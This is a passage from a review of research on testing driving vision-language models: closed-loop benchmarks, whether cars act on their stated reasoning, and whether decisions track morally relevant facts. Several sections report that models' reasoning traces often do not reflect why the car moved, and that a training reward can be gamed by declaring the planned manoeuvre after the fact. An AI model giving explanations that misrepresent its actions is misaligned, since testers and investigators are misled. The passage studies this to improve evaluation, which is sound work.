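In *MTRDrive*, Luo, Qian and colleagues (2025) show that a model's written reasoning can stay good on unfamiliar roads while its driving decisions get much worse. Their model looks up similar past scenes and can call on an object detector before it decides. It chose the right combination of path and speed 82.6% of the time on the dataset it had trained on, but only 33.5% of the time on a set of roadwork scenes it had not trained on. The ratings of its written risk assessment, reasoning and scene description stayed at about 80% on both.

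The detector and the stored scenes did not prevent the drop in accuracy, though they may have reduced it. A general model with 72 billion parameters, more than twenty times as many as MTRDrive, got 29.7% of the roadwork decisions right. Most of MTRDrive's drop was in choosing where to steer, where accuracy fell from 93% to 44%. Its accuracy in choosing speed fell from 85% to 72%. This makes sense because slowing down is usually right at roadworks, but the way through is different every time.

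### Closed-loop results from 2026

In *SteerVLA*, Gao, Tan and colleagues (2026) report results for rare situations in which the car's decisions affect what it faces next. One model looks at the scene, writes a reasoning trace and issues a detailed instruction, such as to slow down sharply and move slightly right. A second model receives the instruction, but not the trace, and drives. They tested the pair in CARLA, a driving simulator, on a benchmark of 220 scenarios, and separately examined 11 long-tail scenarios, including accidents, construction sites and blocked junctions. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each infraction.

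SteerVLA beat the previous best system, SimLingo, by 4.77 points overall and by 8.04 on the long-tail scenarios. A larger gain where driving is harder is what one would hope for from reasoning, but most of the overall gain came from splitting the work between two models. With SimLingo's original instructions, this split raised the score from SimLingo's 85.94 to 88.81. Adding both more detailed instructions and reasoning traces raised it to 90.71, so the traces account for an unknown part of the last 1.9 points. This breakdown covers only the full benchmark, not the long-tail scenarios separately.

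The content of the traces is also similar to nuReasoning's. They record what other road users are doing, for instance that a red car one lane to the left is travelling at 6.1 metres per second. Gao and colleagues built them from the exact positions that a simulator supplies. Here too, the useful "reasoning" may consist largely of information about where things are.

SteerVLA's planning time is a serious limitation. The system takes 2.51 seconds to produce a plan, but the test requires a new one every twentieth of a second of simulated time, so the simulation has to pause while the model produces each plan. Gao and colleagues say they have not yet tried to make it faster. Until they do, the result shows what the system would choose with unlimited time. AutoMoT also reports leading closed-loop results on rare situations, but it is designed to act without waiting for its slower reasoning component.

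One of Gao and colleagues' examples shows why closed-loop tests are useful. When a vehicle blocks the lane after a right turn, SteerVLA and SimLingo both give the instruction to slow down and follow it, so grading only their explanations would have given both full marks. But SteerVLA brakes at once, while SimLingo brakes late and hits the vehicle.

Open-loop scores miss errors that build up over time. If a plan drifts 20 centimetres towards a cyclist, the next recorded image still shows the car where the human driver had it, so the error doesn't carry over. On the road, the next plan would start from the drifted position. Open-loop scores also don't measure whether the car recovers from a mistake or gets permanently stuck behind an obstacle.

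Tests that replay recorded pedestrians can't show how the car affects other people. A recorded pedestrian crosses at the same pace even if the tested car creeps towards her the whole time. AlpaSim has this limitation because its pedestrians replay a recording. To find out whether a car hurries people, a tester needs simulated people who can hesitate, step back or speed up, or a closed track with actors and very low speeds.

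A developer who wants to claim that reasoning improves driving could run the missing experiment in such a simulator. It would compare a model trained without reasons with the same model trained on them, and test the second model both with and without writing out its reasons. The simulated traffic would keep moving during every delay. The experiment would need more scenes than anyone has used so far. By a standard calculation, distinguishing a failure rate of 17% from one of 11%, the difference in Alpamayo's off-road results, takes about 520 independent scenes per version, while NVIDIA used 75. Running every version on the same scenes would reduce the number needed, but measuring failures as rare as hitting a pedestrian would require far more.

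## Testing whether the car acts on the reasons it states

A reasoning trace can be sensible and still have nothing to do with why the car made a manoeuvre. Suppose a car follows a cyclist, and its trace reads "stay behind the cyclist because the double solid line forbids passing". The planner may have kept the car there only because it was continuing the car's existing motion at the cyclist's speed. A tester could not tell from this scene which explanation was correct. But if the car comes up behind the next cyclist at full speed, the same planner might cross the line, which a tester who believed the trace would not have expected.

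Developers often present traces as explanations. *ORION* (2025), which introduced a vision-language-action model, cites selected scenes in which the trajectory follows the stated decision as evidence of "surprising interpretability". *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "functional" reasoning, which improves the driving, from "faithful" reasoning, which reflects how the model actually arrives at its action. A faithful model's actions must match its stated reasons, but even a match in every scene wouldn't prove that the model is faithful. The same image or navigation instruction can produce both the stated reason and the trajectory without either influencing the other.

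A tester therefore has to find out how often the path matches the text, and also whether changing the text would change the path.

### Measuring coherence

Wagner and colleagues measure reasoning-action coherence on KITScenes LongTail, the German dataset also used for the multi-maneuver score. They split the five-second plan into its first three seconds and its last two. Each part has one steering action and one speed action, which gives four comparisons per scene.

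A small language model converts the matching part of the trace into an embedding, in which texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Each possible action, such as slowing down or keeping speed, has a reference embedding too. The trace counts as stating the action whose reference is closest:

*ŷ* = arg max over *c* of cos(*z*, *μ*_c)

Here *z* is the embedding of the trace, *μ*_c is the reference for action *c*, and the cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction. "Ease off behind the cyclist" might score 0.8 against slowing down and 0.5 against keeping speed, so it counts as slowing down. Simple rules then sort the trajectory into the same categories. If three of the four actions match, coherence is 0.75, and a scene is fully coherent only if all four match.

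A classifier that misreads the text would produce false disagreements. Wagner and colleagues tested theirs with synonyms and paraphrases in English, Spanish and Chinese. It scored 0.95 out of 1, slightly better than a judge model twenty times its size, so rewording probably explains little of the results below. Omissions are a bigger worry because the formula, as described, picks a category for every text, even one that never mentions steering. The general-purpose models were prompted for both steering and speed, while the Alpamayo models wrote their usual short trace, which may mention only one of the two. Some of Alpamayo's incoherence may therefore come from actions that the classifier filled in.

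The table gives results for ten models. Its last three columns compare each model's own path with one built from its stated actions.

| Model | All stated actions executed | Average match | Own path, score | Stated actions, score | Stated actions win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 29% | 59% | 3.13 | 3.90 | 86% |
| OneVL | 39% | 77% | 3.91 | 4.42 | 80% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16% | 61% | 4.69 | 4.30 | 46% |
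| Alpamayo 2 | 14% | 56% | 5.06 | 4.69 | 38% |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 50% | 67% | 3.65 | 4.01 | 76% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 44% | 77% | 4.40 | 4.55 | 68% |
| Molmo2-ER | 3% | 50% | 2.15 | 3.49 | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39% | 73% | 4.05 | 4.10 | 61% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 33% | 71% | 4.18 | 4.31 | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 61% | 3.57 | 3.89 | 85% |

In half of the scenes, even the most coherent model failed to execute at least one action it had stated. Alpamayo 2, the best planner, executed all its stated actions in only 14% of scenes. The general-purpose models did so in 21% to 42% of scenes when switched to Spanish or Chinese.

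The 14% is low partly because it requires all four matches in the same scene. Alpamayo 2 executed 56% of its stated actions on average, so if the four matches were independent, all four would occur in 0.56⁴, or about 10%, of scenes. The extremes in the table are also hard to interpret, because Molmo2-ER and Cosmos-Reason2 often copied the car's past path instead of planning, and the scorer then substituted a path at constant speed and heading. After that substitution, a model would look coherent if it had stated "keep speed, go straight" and incoherent if it had stated "slow down", even though it had not planned a path in either case.

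People judging the same kind of output found much less disagreement. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) collected 150 traces and trajectories from Alpamayo 1.5 in simulation. They first set aside 50 traces that were wrong about the scene, unsafe or illogical. In 26 of the other 100, the trajectory failed to perform the stated manoeuvre. Wagner and colleagues' figure for the same model implies some mismatch in 84% of scenes. The two studies used different scenes and different tests. People judged whether the car did roughly what the trace stated, while Wagner and colleagues' measure required four separate labels to agree.

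A car can seem to contradict its stated reason just because the road curves. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the trace reads "nudge left" to avoid a bin, but the car ends up 6.58 metres to the right of its initial heading. The lane bends right, and the car did move left within it, from 0.96 metres right of centre to 0.54 metres left. Yu and colleagues also tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as an automatic judge of whether trace and path matched. When they gave it the distance of each point on the path from the lane centre, the number of the 74 matching pairs it wrongly flagged fell from 15 to 4.

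The real mismatches matter for safety, since 7 of the 26 trajectories that departed from a sound trace were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that followed one. The numbers are small, and one person labelled most of the pairs alone.

### When the words and the path disagree

A mismatch could mean that the model described a good manoeuvre but drove a bad one, or the reverse. To find out which, Wagner and colleagues fed the stated actions into a kinematic model, a simple description of how a car moves. It converts a phrase such as "slow down and steer slightly left" into fixed amounts of braking and steering, which differ above and below 60 kilometres an hour.

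The paths that resulted from the stated actions scored better than the models' own paths for eight of the ten models. For those eight, they scored higher in 61% to 86% of the scenes where the two paths' scores differed. Only the two Alpamayo models did better with their own paths.

The result is suggestive, but the comparison favours the kinematic model because Wagner and colleagues tuned it on expert trajectories from their own training scenes, whereas the ten models had no training on the dataset. Part of the gain may come from smooth, well-calibrated paths. Molmo2-ER improved most, from 2.15 to 3.49, but a smooth plan that resembles none of the reference paths scores 3.5. Running the stated actions from one scene in a different scene would show how much of the gain depends on the actions being right.

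For the strongest planners, the comparison probably errs the other way, by underrating their stated actions. Even the expert drivers' actions scored only 5.93 out of 10 after passing through the kinematic model, because a few words about steering and speed leave out most of the detail in a path. Alpamayo 2's stated actions may therefore have been better than their score of 4.69 suggests.

### Does the text influence the path?

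The earlier comparison of planners found that hiding the reasoning text from the trajectory decoder, or cutting it short, barely changed driving scores. Wagner and colleagues also corrupted the text by raising the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, until the two Alpamayo models produced nonsense. Driving scores fell only moderately. AutoVLA was unsuitable for this test because one temperature setting controls both its text and its path, so raising it could worsen the path directly.

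A model can drive sensibly even when its stated reasoning is nonsense, because its decoder has other sources of information. In the Alpamayo models, the decoder can draw directly on the stored results of processing the camera images. OneVL derives its actions from internal tokens generated before the text, and a separate component writes the explanation, so changing the explanation cannot change the car's path.

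The car's own motion offers another route. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained versions of the same vision-language model on about 50,000 samples of real driving, removing one kind of information at a time. These are their scores for three-second plans in a simulator where other road users don't react:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Images, motion and navigation data, reasoning | 92.4 |
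| The same without reasoning | 92.6 |
| Motion and navigation data only | 92.5 |
| Images and reasoning only | 79.2 |

The third version drove without visual input. Its score is evidence about the test as much as about the models, because if a planner can do this well by continuing its past motion, the test can hardly detect whether reasoning helps. The same weakness affects another experiment, in which replacing the stated decision with an incompatible one from another scene lowered the score by only 0.2 points.

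Song and colleagues ran a different experiment whose result is harder to explain away. They mirrored the sideways part of the car's recorded motion, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right, but did not change the images. The planned direction also reversed. In every case they inspected, the text still gave correct reasons for the original turn.

Driving scores can also hide an effect, since two different paths may score the same. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, measured how far the path itself moved when they edited the text. They deleted it, rewrote the decision to contradict the original, or inserted a decision from another scene. Because a model may react to any change of wording, they also paraphrased each trace without changing its meaning and subtracted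 that shift:

effect of an edit = shift after the edit − shift after a paraphrase

For scale, they blanked the cameras and measured that shift as well. The averages are in metres:

| Model | Text deleted | Decision contradicted | Decision from another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
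| Alpamayo 1.5 | <0.01 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

For ORION, contradicting the decision had no more effect than rewording it. This undercuts its makers' claim, which they based on selected scenes. AutoVLA reacted more to missing text than to contradictory text. For Alpamayo 1.5, deleting the text changed almost nothing, but contradicting it moved the path by 0.64 metres on average and 2.1 metres at the end.

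This helps to explain why removing the text had so little effect in Wagner and colleagues' experiment. A trace that agrees with the images may give the decoder no new information, so deleting it makes no difference. A tester who only deletes the text would therefore miss that a trace contradicting the images shifts the path.

Manalu and colleagues call the link between the stated reasons and the car's path weak. Contradicting Alpamayo 1.5's decision had the largest effect of any change in meaning, yet it moved the path only about a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did. But blanking the cameras is a drastic intervention, and average distance doesn't show whether the manoeuvre changed. A two-metre shift would hardly matter along the lane, but sideways it could put the car across the double line.

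Their results also show why coherence is a poor substitute for a causal test. On one dataset, AutoVLA's path went to the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes where the trace announced a move left or right. Contradicting its text on that dataset moved the path by less than a tenth of what blanking the cameras did. Alpamayo 1.5 went the stated way in only 71 of 155 scenes, although its text had more influence. (That count depends on which side the path ends up on, so bends in the road may have produced some of the mismatches.)

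*VLADriveBench* found a stronger influence. On an empty simulated road, Alpamayo 1.5 planned to go slower when reasons to brake were inserted into its traces, and faster when reasons to accelerate were inserted. In a closed-loop run with an invented car in the text, small changes to each plan added up, and after 5.9 seconds the vehicle had covered 20.1 metres (about a third of the route) less than normal. An empty road may exaggerate the effect, though, because it gives the decoder little information that competes with the text. The simulator's images were also unfamiliar to the model, which sometimes wrote about speed bumps and animals that weren't there.

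By contrast, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) report in *CausalDriveBench* that Alpamayo 1.5's path stayed the same whatever contradictory reasons they inserted. They tried this on one scene, so it shows only that the stated reasons can fail to affect the path. Across 13 models, they also found almost no correlation (−0.1) between how well a model answered cause-and-effect questions and the size of its trajectory errors. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.6 and 0.5.

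### What a trace is evidence of

Wagner and colleagues draw an optimistic conclusion from the models whose stated actions are better than the paths they produce, describing such a model as "a good planner trapped behind a bad decoder". They think traces are more trustworthy for an audit than people assume. They also argue that a sound design would let the language model choose actions in words and leave conventional control software to execute them. The car would then, by construction, do what the text states, and testers would only have to check whether the stated action is right.

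By contrast, research on language models outside driving has found that a model's written reasoning can misrepresent how it reached its answer. Song and colleagues likewise regard the reasoning of driving models as a by-product of training, and Manalu and colleagues warn that plausible reasoning is not necessarily a faithful explanation.

Much of this dispute arises because people use traces as evidence of different things. If a model writes in its trace that the car should slow for a pedestrian, and the car doesn't slow, the trace is fair evidence that the model can work out the right action, but it doesn't explain why the car kept going. An approval body that graded such traces would rate the car as a better driver than it is, and after a collision the trace would mislead investigators about the cause. The KITScenes results support using traces to find out what a model can work out, but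 not as a record of why a car acted. Wagner and colleagues accept that their measure covers stated reasoning and not the network's internal computation.

The case for making a car obey its stated reasoning is also weakest for the best planners. The models that gained were mostly poor planners that nobody would put on the road, while the two best lost 0.37 and 0.39 points. Reasoning traces are often wrong, and a car built to obey them would carry out the faulty ones too. Of the 50 traces that Yu and colleagues rejected, 43 relied on something the scene didn't support and 7 proposed an unsafe manoeuvre (a trace could fail on more than one count). Only 16 of 42 traces about changing lanes were reliable.

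### Training a closer link

Developers can reward a model during training when its path matches its text, as NVIDIA did with Alpamayo. A comparison by Manalu and colleagues suggests that this training makes the text influence the path more. Inserting a decision from another scene moved the path by 0.07 metres in the downloadable Alpamayo R1, which lacks this training, and by 0.48 metres in Alpamayo 1.5. VLADriveBench also found effects three to five times weaker in R1.

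When a model drives better after reinforcement learning, better reasoning may not be the cause. Foutter and colleagues had an annotator compare the reasoning traces of two Alpamayo versions, from before and after reinforcement learning, on 200 samples. The later version often planned more accurately even where its reasoning was no better or was worse.

*WorkDrive* (2026), a training method for roadworks, rewards a model when the manoeuvre it declares matches the average curvature of its path. The model can earn this reward by steering as it declared, but also by learning to declare whatever it was going to do anyway. The path's curvature also includes the bend of the road, so the reward may sometimes penalize a correct description.

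Foutter and colleagues try to close this loophole by checking more than the last step. Their critic model, Pinocchio, assesses whether the scene description fits the images, the justification follows from the description, the decision follows from the justification, and the path fits both the decision and the justification. Training with it raised measured faithfulness by 4% over training that rewarded only a match between reasoning and action, and by 18% over training on path error alone. Because the method trains for consistency, these gains are less telling than the model's response to images the researchers altered to create rare situations. The model responded 1.6 times as strongly as an existing leading model. The images were synthetic, so the figure may differ on real roads.

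Correcting the car's written reasoning while it is driving is no substitute for this training. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026), a study of robots, describes a case in which correcting a false statement in a robot's reasoning hardly changed its action.

### A procedure for testers

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey from NVIDIA, recommend separate checks of whether the reasoning fits the scene, whether the action depends on it, and whether the car is safe in closed-loop driving. With the cyclist scene as an example, a tester could proceed as follows:

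1. Judge the trace before looking at the path. Is there a double line, and is staying behind an acceptable manoeuvre under the reference behaviour? Keep faulty traces in a separate group.
2. Compare the path with the stated manoeuvre, measuring positions from the lane and from the cyclist. Record "not stated" when the trace leaves out steering or speed.
3. Fix the random starting numbers, put the original text back in and confirm that the path stays the same. Then paraphrase the text to see how much wording alone matters.
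4. Reverse the decision, for instance to "pass the cyclist because the oncoming lane is clear", and write down the expected change before running the model. Tang and colleagues advise keeping such edits plausible and looking for a change of manoeuvre, not an exact match of points. Delete the text and blank the cameras in separate runs for comparison.
5. Restore the text, remove the cyclist from every camera image, shadow included, and let the model write a new trace. When Manalu and colleagues removed objects this way, the new traces stopped citing them, but the paths didn't always follow the new traces.
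6. Repeat the reversed decision in a closed-loop simulator, where small shifts can add up.

If reversing the stated decision doesn't change the car's path, the tester should judge the car only by its behaviour and not treat its explanations as evidence of why it acted. If the path changes to match the reversed decision, the traces need as much testing as the driving, because a false statement that a lane is empty could send the car into oncoming traffic.

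## Testing whether decisions follow morally relevant facts

A car can do what its reasoning trace states and still decide for no good reason. Suppose it crosses the double line to give a cyclist room while the oncoming lane is empty. Many careful judges would accept that choice. But if the car would also have crossed with a lorry approaching, its choice was acceptable only by luck, and a tester who saw only the empty road could not know this.

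Reason-responsiveness is the degree to which a decision changes when the facts that ought to matter change. The idea comes from philosophical work on responsibility, where John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued in 1998 that people have the control needed to be answerable for their actions only if whatever produces those actions can recognize reasons and act on them. A man who hands over his wallet under hypnosis lacks that control, because he would hand it over however good his reasons for keeping it. Later philosophers extended the idea to machines as the "tracking" condition of meaningful human control, the concept behind the expert interviews about the cyclist. This condition requires a system's behaviour to change when the human reasons that bear on a situation change.

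A car fails this condition if it ignores a morally relevant fact, such as the lorry, or reacts to an irrelevant one, such as the make of the bicycle. Neither failure shows up in a single scene, so a tester has to vary the facts.

### Thirteen reasons in a prompt

Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) did this with the cyclist scene in *CARE-Drive*. They gave a vision-language model a still image from a driving simulator, seen from the driver's position, and supplied the other facts as text. The cyclist is 10 metres ahead, riding at 13 kilometres an hour, and the car has been following for 24 seconds. The model had to choose between overtaking across the double line and staying behind. Because language models can answer the same prompt differently, the researchers ran every condition 30 times on each of three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano).

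Some prompts also contained a policy based on the 13 categories of reasons from the expert interviews. Under this policy, avoiding physical harm came first, and the model had to weigh the other reasons, including legality, by stated principles. The policy did not mention this scene or the manoeuvre the experts preferred. Two of the prompts also included instructions either to reason step by step or to set out the benefits and risks of both options before choosing. The table gives the number of runs, out of 30, in which each model overtook on an empty road.

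| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasons | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Reasons, step by step | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| Reasons, both options compared | 30 | 25 | 11 |

No model ever overtook without the reasons, but when they were included, GPT-4.1 overtook every time it had to reason step by step or compare the options. In 360 further runs with GPT-4.1, every explanation described crossing the line as illegal.

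The added text caused the change, since the researchers controlled the prompt, but it is much less clear which part of the text was responsible. A model with no other instructions may treat the law as binding. Telling it to weigh legality against other considerations in effect permits it to break the law, and it might do so without responding to any of the 13 reasons. Every prompt with reasons contained all 13, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the permission. It would have helped to add a condition with the same 13 reasons but with legality ranked alongside safety as something the car may not trade away. A model that follows the reasons should then stay behind.

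The standard of success also favours overtaking. Suryana and colleagues chose the prompt for their second stage partly by how often its output matched the experts' view, which the researchers describe as a recommendation to overtake, so the chosen prompt will naturally produce a lot of overtaking. In the interviews, though, the experts had mostly answered a question about what the people in the scene would do next.

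### An equation for the decision

In the second stage the researchers kept GPT-4.1, the 13 reasons and the instruction to compare both options, and varied the situation. The image now always showed an oncoming car. The text gave one of five times to collision with that car, said whether another vehicle was behind and whether the passenger was in a hurry, and put the wait behind the cyclist at 12, 18 or 24 seconds. The prompt either asked for an explanation of a few sentences or set no limit. That makes 120 combinations and, at 30 runs each, 3,600 decisions, to which they fitted this equation:

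ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −1.953 + 3.015 *T* + 1.330 *B* − 0.872 *U* − 0.049 *F* − 4.184 *L*

Here *p* is the chance that the model overtakes. *T* is the time to collision with the oncoming car, counted from the moment the overtaking car is alongside the cyclist and rescaled so that 1.7 seconds is 0 and 8.5 seconds is 1. *B* is 1 if there is a vehicle behind, and *U* is 1 if the passenger is in a hurry. *F* is the wait, rescaled so that 12 seconds is 0 and 24 seconds is 1. *L* is 1 if the prompt asks for a short explanation.

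Take the longest gap, a car behind, a passenger with no hurry, the shortest wait and no limit on the explanation. The right-hand side is −1.953 + 3.015 + 1.330 = 2.392, so

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−2.392) ≈ 92%

If the model is asked for a short explanation and nothing else changes, the sum falls by 4.184 to −1.792, and the chance of overtaking drops to about 14%. Without that request, shrinking the gap to the oncoming car from 8.5 seconds to 1.7 would lower the chance only to 35%. According to the equation, then, an instruction about how much to write affects the decision more than varying the gap across its whole tested range.

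Suryana and colleagues treat explanation length as "reasoning bandwidth", which seems reasonable because a model limited to a few sentences has less room to work through the options. The length instruction therefore changes more than the wording. But a car on the road would need the short answers, which took 4 to 6 seconds on average. Answers without a limit took 17 to 20 seconds, by which time the oncoming car would probably have passed.

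The equation's percentages are rough, so the signs of its terms are more informative than the exact values. With the shortest gap and a car behind, the equation gives 35%, but the researchers measured rates close to zero at that gap. With the longest gap, no car behind and a 24-second wait, it gives 73%, but they measured 93% in the first stage, in what appears to be the same condition. In some conditions the measured rate also levelled off or fell at the longest gaps, which an equation of this form cannot reproduce.

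### Does the model respond to the right facts?

In the last step of the first stage, the researchers had tried GPT-4.1 on three versions of the scene, always with the 13 reasons and a 24-second wait. These are the percentages of runs in which it overtook:

| Scene | Step by step, no limit | Options compared, no limit | Step by step, short | Options compared, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 50 | 77 | 97 | 97 |
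| Oncoming car, 8.5 seconds | 30 | 93 | 0 | 0 |
| Car behind, no oncoming car | 17 | 40 | 10 | 3 |

When the model compared both options with no limit on its explanation, it overtook more often with a car coming than on an empty road. Suryana and colleagues count the 93% as strong agreement with the experts and give it as one reason for choosing this prompt, but the experts had judged only an empty road.

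The rise from 77% to 93% is only five runs in 30. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven, so this is poor evidence that an oncoming car makes the model more likely to cross. Overtaking with 8.5 seconds to spare is also not reckless. The researchers cite a study of real traffic in which drivers passing cyclists had an average of 3.3 seconds. Stating such a comfortable margin in the prompt may even have made the model more likely to cross. Still, an approaching car is only a reason against crossing, so one would expect the rate to drop, and under this prompt there is no sign that it did.

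The short explanations gave the most sensible pattern, with overtaking in 97% of runs on the empty road and in none with a car coming. Brevity increased overtaking on the empty road and eliminated it when a car was coming, so it didn't simply make the model more cautious. The equation doesn't capture this because it is based only on runs with an oncoming car in the picture.

The researchers again asked for short explanations when they connected the model to a simulated car. The car overtook on the empty road and stayed behind when another car was coming. Although the researchers present this as matching their earlier findings, it matches the results for short explanations but not the 93% result that had favored the prompt.

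The limit on explanation length also makes the main result harder to interpret. In their methods section, Suryana and colleagues write that they put no limit on the explanation in the first step, where GPT-4.1 overtook in all 30 runs. In their results section, they write that they asked for a few sentences. The later runs suggest that the second description is right, since step-by-step prompting on the same empty road produced 29 overtakes in 30 runs with short explanations and only 15 in 30 without a limit. If the first description is right, the number of overtakes fell from 30 to 15 when they repeated the test.

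The effect of a car behind is even harder to interpret. When there was no oncoming traffic, a car behind made overtaking less frequent under all four prompts. In the second stage, where a car was always coming, it multiplied the odds of overtaking by 3.8. A driver could justify either response, because a growing queue is a reason to pass, but the following driver might pull out too, which is a reason to wait. Still, it is hard to see why a car behind should discourage overtaking on a clear road and encourage it when another car is approaching. The researchers discuss only the increase.

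They were surprised that a hurried passenger made overtaking less likely, since people under time pressure take more risks. But human drivers may be the wrong comparison for the model. Philosophers distinguish a reason that moves someone to act from a reason that justifies the act. Being late for a meeting explains why a driver squeezes past a cyclist, but it does little to justify the risk to the cyclist. A model could therefore reasonably ignore the hurry. It is odder that the hurry made overtaking less likely, perhaps because the model treats any mention of hurry as a warning sign.

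The length of the wait had no detectable effect, but the test was unlikely to show one. The researchers report that cyclists become uncomfortable after a car has followed them for 10 seconds, and the shortest wait they tested was 12 seconds. Comparing 5 seconds with 5 minutes would have been more revealing.

Two further limits affect how far the results apply to vehicles. The model received the car behind, the hurry and the time to collision as text, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would detect them through cameras and sensors. The models are also old. GPT-5.2 was already available when the researchers wrote, but they left it out because of cost and access. Nobody seems to have published a repeat with a newer model, although the code is public and a repeat would take only a few thousand short queries.

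### The same facts in three languages

Bao, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Probing Large Language Models for Autonomous Driving Behavior*, covered more situations in less depth. They described four everyday scenes in text: merging onto a motorway, yielding to a merging vehicle, following a cyclist and approaching a pedestrian at a crossing. For each scene, they drew 1,500 combinations of weather, light, distances, speeds, road users and passenger urgency, and divided them among nine pairings of a model (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 3.1) with a language (English, Chinese or French). For each combination, the model selected one of three options, ranked from aggressive to conservative.

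Behind the cyclist, the models chose to follow in 1,127 cases, to close the gap and gauge her reaction in 210, and to honk lightly and overtake in 163. More space ahead made overtaking more likely, while rain, darkness, a slippery road or a child on the bicycle made following more likely. These effects are sensible, but the options did not include passing quietly with plenty of room, which many careful drivers would choose. Some of the apparent caution may only reflect how unpleasant the alternatives to following were.

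The language of the prompt also affected decisions, even though the facts were the same. To compare factors, Bao and colleagues report the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in each. On that scale, English prompts raised the chance of following the cyclist by 3.5 percentage points, while the cyclist being a child raised it by 4.0. On the motorway, French prompts raised the chance of forcing a merge by 6.9 points, while extra space raised it by 4.1.

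The researchers translated their prompts back into English and found that the meaning had survived, which makes a translation error less likely. The difference might be defensible if French text hints at French roads, where different rules and habits apply. In that case, naming the country in every prompt should shrink the difference, which would be easy to test. The language effect is less certain in the yielding scene, where the researchers write that Chinese prompts made the models more cautious, but the coefficient in their table has the opposite sign.

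Urgency made these models more assertive, whereas it had made GPT-4.1 more reluctant, but the two studies may not have tested the same thing. In the *CARE-Drive* prompts, the passenger was simply in a hurry. Bao and colleagues used a scale that ran from no urgency through being late for work to a medical emergency, and fitted a single coefficient to all of it. A reason-responsive model should treat the last two very differently, because needing a hospital can justify a manoeuvre that being late for work cannot, but a single coefficient can't show whether a model does this.

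A model can also look safe because it doesn't respond at all. With English prompts, Llama chose to follow the cyclist every time. At the pedestrian crossing, GPT-4o and Llama always chose to slow down while continuing forward, to see what the pedestrian would do. The pedestrian might be standing still 100 metres away, or walking towards the crossing 10 metres ahead with her eyes on her phone, and the answer was the same. Bao and colleagues interpret this as a shared concern for pedestrians. It may be, but a more protective option was available, which was to slow right down or stop and let her cross, and no combination of facts led either model to take it. (DeepSeek occasionally chose something else. Its reported answers add up to 1,500, although the design gave each model only about a third of the cases.)

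### Judging more than the verdict

These experiments, like most research on machine morality, score only the model's final choice. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, reviews 69 evaluations of language models' moral competence from 2020 to mid-2025. All but one asked for a verdict on a case, and 52 compared verdicts with a reference answer. Only 28 checked whether a model judged similar cases alike, and only three checked whether it could tell that it needed more information. None tested whether a model's verdicts rested on the justifications it gave, which is the moral counterpart of reasoning-action coherence.

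The reviewers' main complaint is that nearly every evaluation presents a case with the important facts already picked out, which they compare to "doing 99% of the work on behalf of the model". This applies to both driving studies. Stating in the prompt whether a vehicle is behind signals to the model that this may matter. On the road, the model must pick that fact out from shop signs, parked cars and rain on the lens. Snoswell and colleagues call this ability moral sensitivity, and want to test it with long recordings that are not trimmed to the decisive moment. Driving suits this proposal unusually well because fleets already hold such recordings. The tests would be expensive because most of the footage contains nothing of interest, but a tester could hide a few chosen scenes in hours of ordinary traffic.

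They also argue that moral questions on which reasonable people disagree have no single correct answer to score against. They instead propose four criteria for a reasonable agent: its verdicts stay within an acceptable range, it can justify them adequately, it treats morally similar situations alike, and its mistakes are understandable. Scoring against a set of acceptable manoeuvres tests the first. GPT-4.1 does worse on the third than it would against a simple pass mark. On the empty road, with identical prompts, it overtook in 23 runs and stayed behind in 7. Either choice may be acceptable, but nothing in the scene explains the difference, and a cyclist could not predict what the car would do.

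When testing for changes, a tester can often say which way a decision should move without settling what the right decision is, an advantage the review doesn't mention. For example, people who disagree about whether a vehicle should cross the line on an empty road will still agree that an approaching lorry makes crossing worse.

Oh and Lee (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*. They showed vision-language models videos of accidents and masked either an object that had helped cause the accident or one that had not. People changed their decision to stop, slow down or keep going only when the object that had helped cause the accident was masked. The models changed theirs about equally often in both cases. These were small open models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, that the researchers had fine-tuned themselves, so larger ones may do better. But counting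 changed decisions is not enough on its own, because a model that changes its decision whenever anything in the picture changes would score well.

They also found that training models to reason about what would have prevented an accident made one of them, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, more inclined to stop in general. Its correct answers rose from 22% to 46% when it should stop, but fell from 59% to 45% when it should keep its speed. On a test made up only of added dangers, this change would have looked like a gain in responsiveness.

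### Separating reasons from wording

A better test starts with a written prediction for every change, made before anyone runs the model. For a car that is behind the cyclist with a clear view of an empty lane, the predictions could look like this:

| Change | Expected effect on crossing the line |
|---|---|
| A lorry approaches in the oncoming lane | Large fall |
| A bend hides the road beyond 50 metres | Fall to zero |
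| The cyclist pulls in and waves the car past | Rise |
| The passenger is late for work | No rise |
| The car behind is blue instead of red | None |
| The same facts in other words | None |
| The explanation may have only three sentences | None |

The waving cyclist case identifies models that respond to every new fact with more caution, and the blue car case identifies those that react merely because another vehicle is mentioned. Changes to the cyclist's age or appearance belong in a separate test for unequal treatment, because people disagree about whether these should affect the decision.

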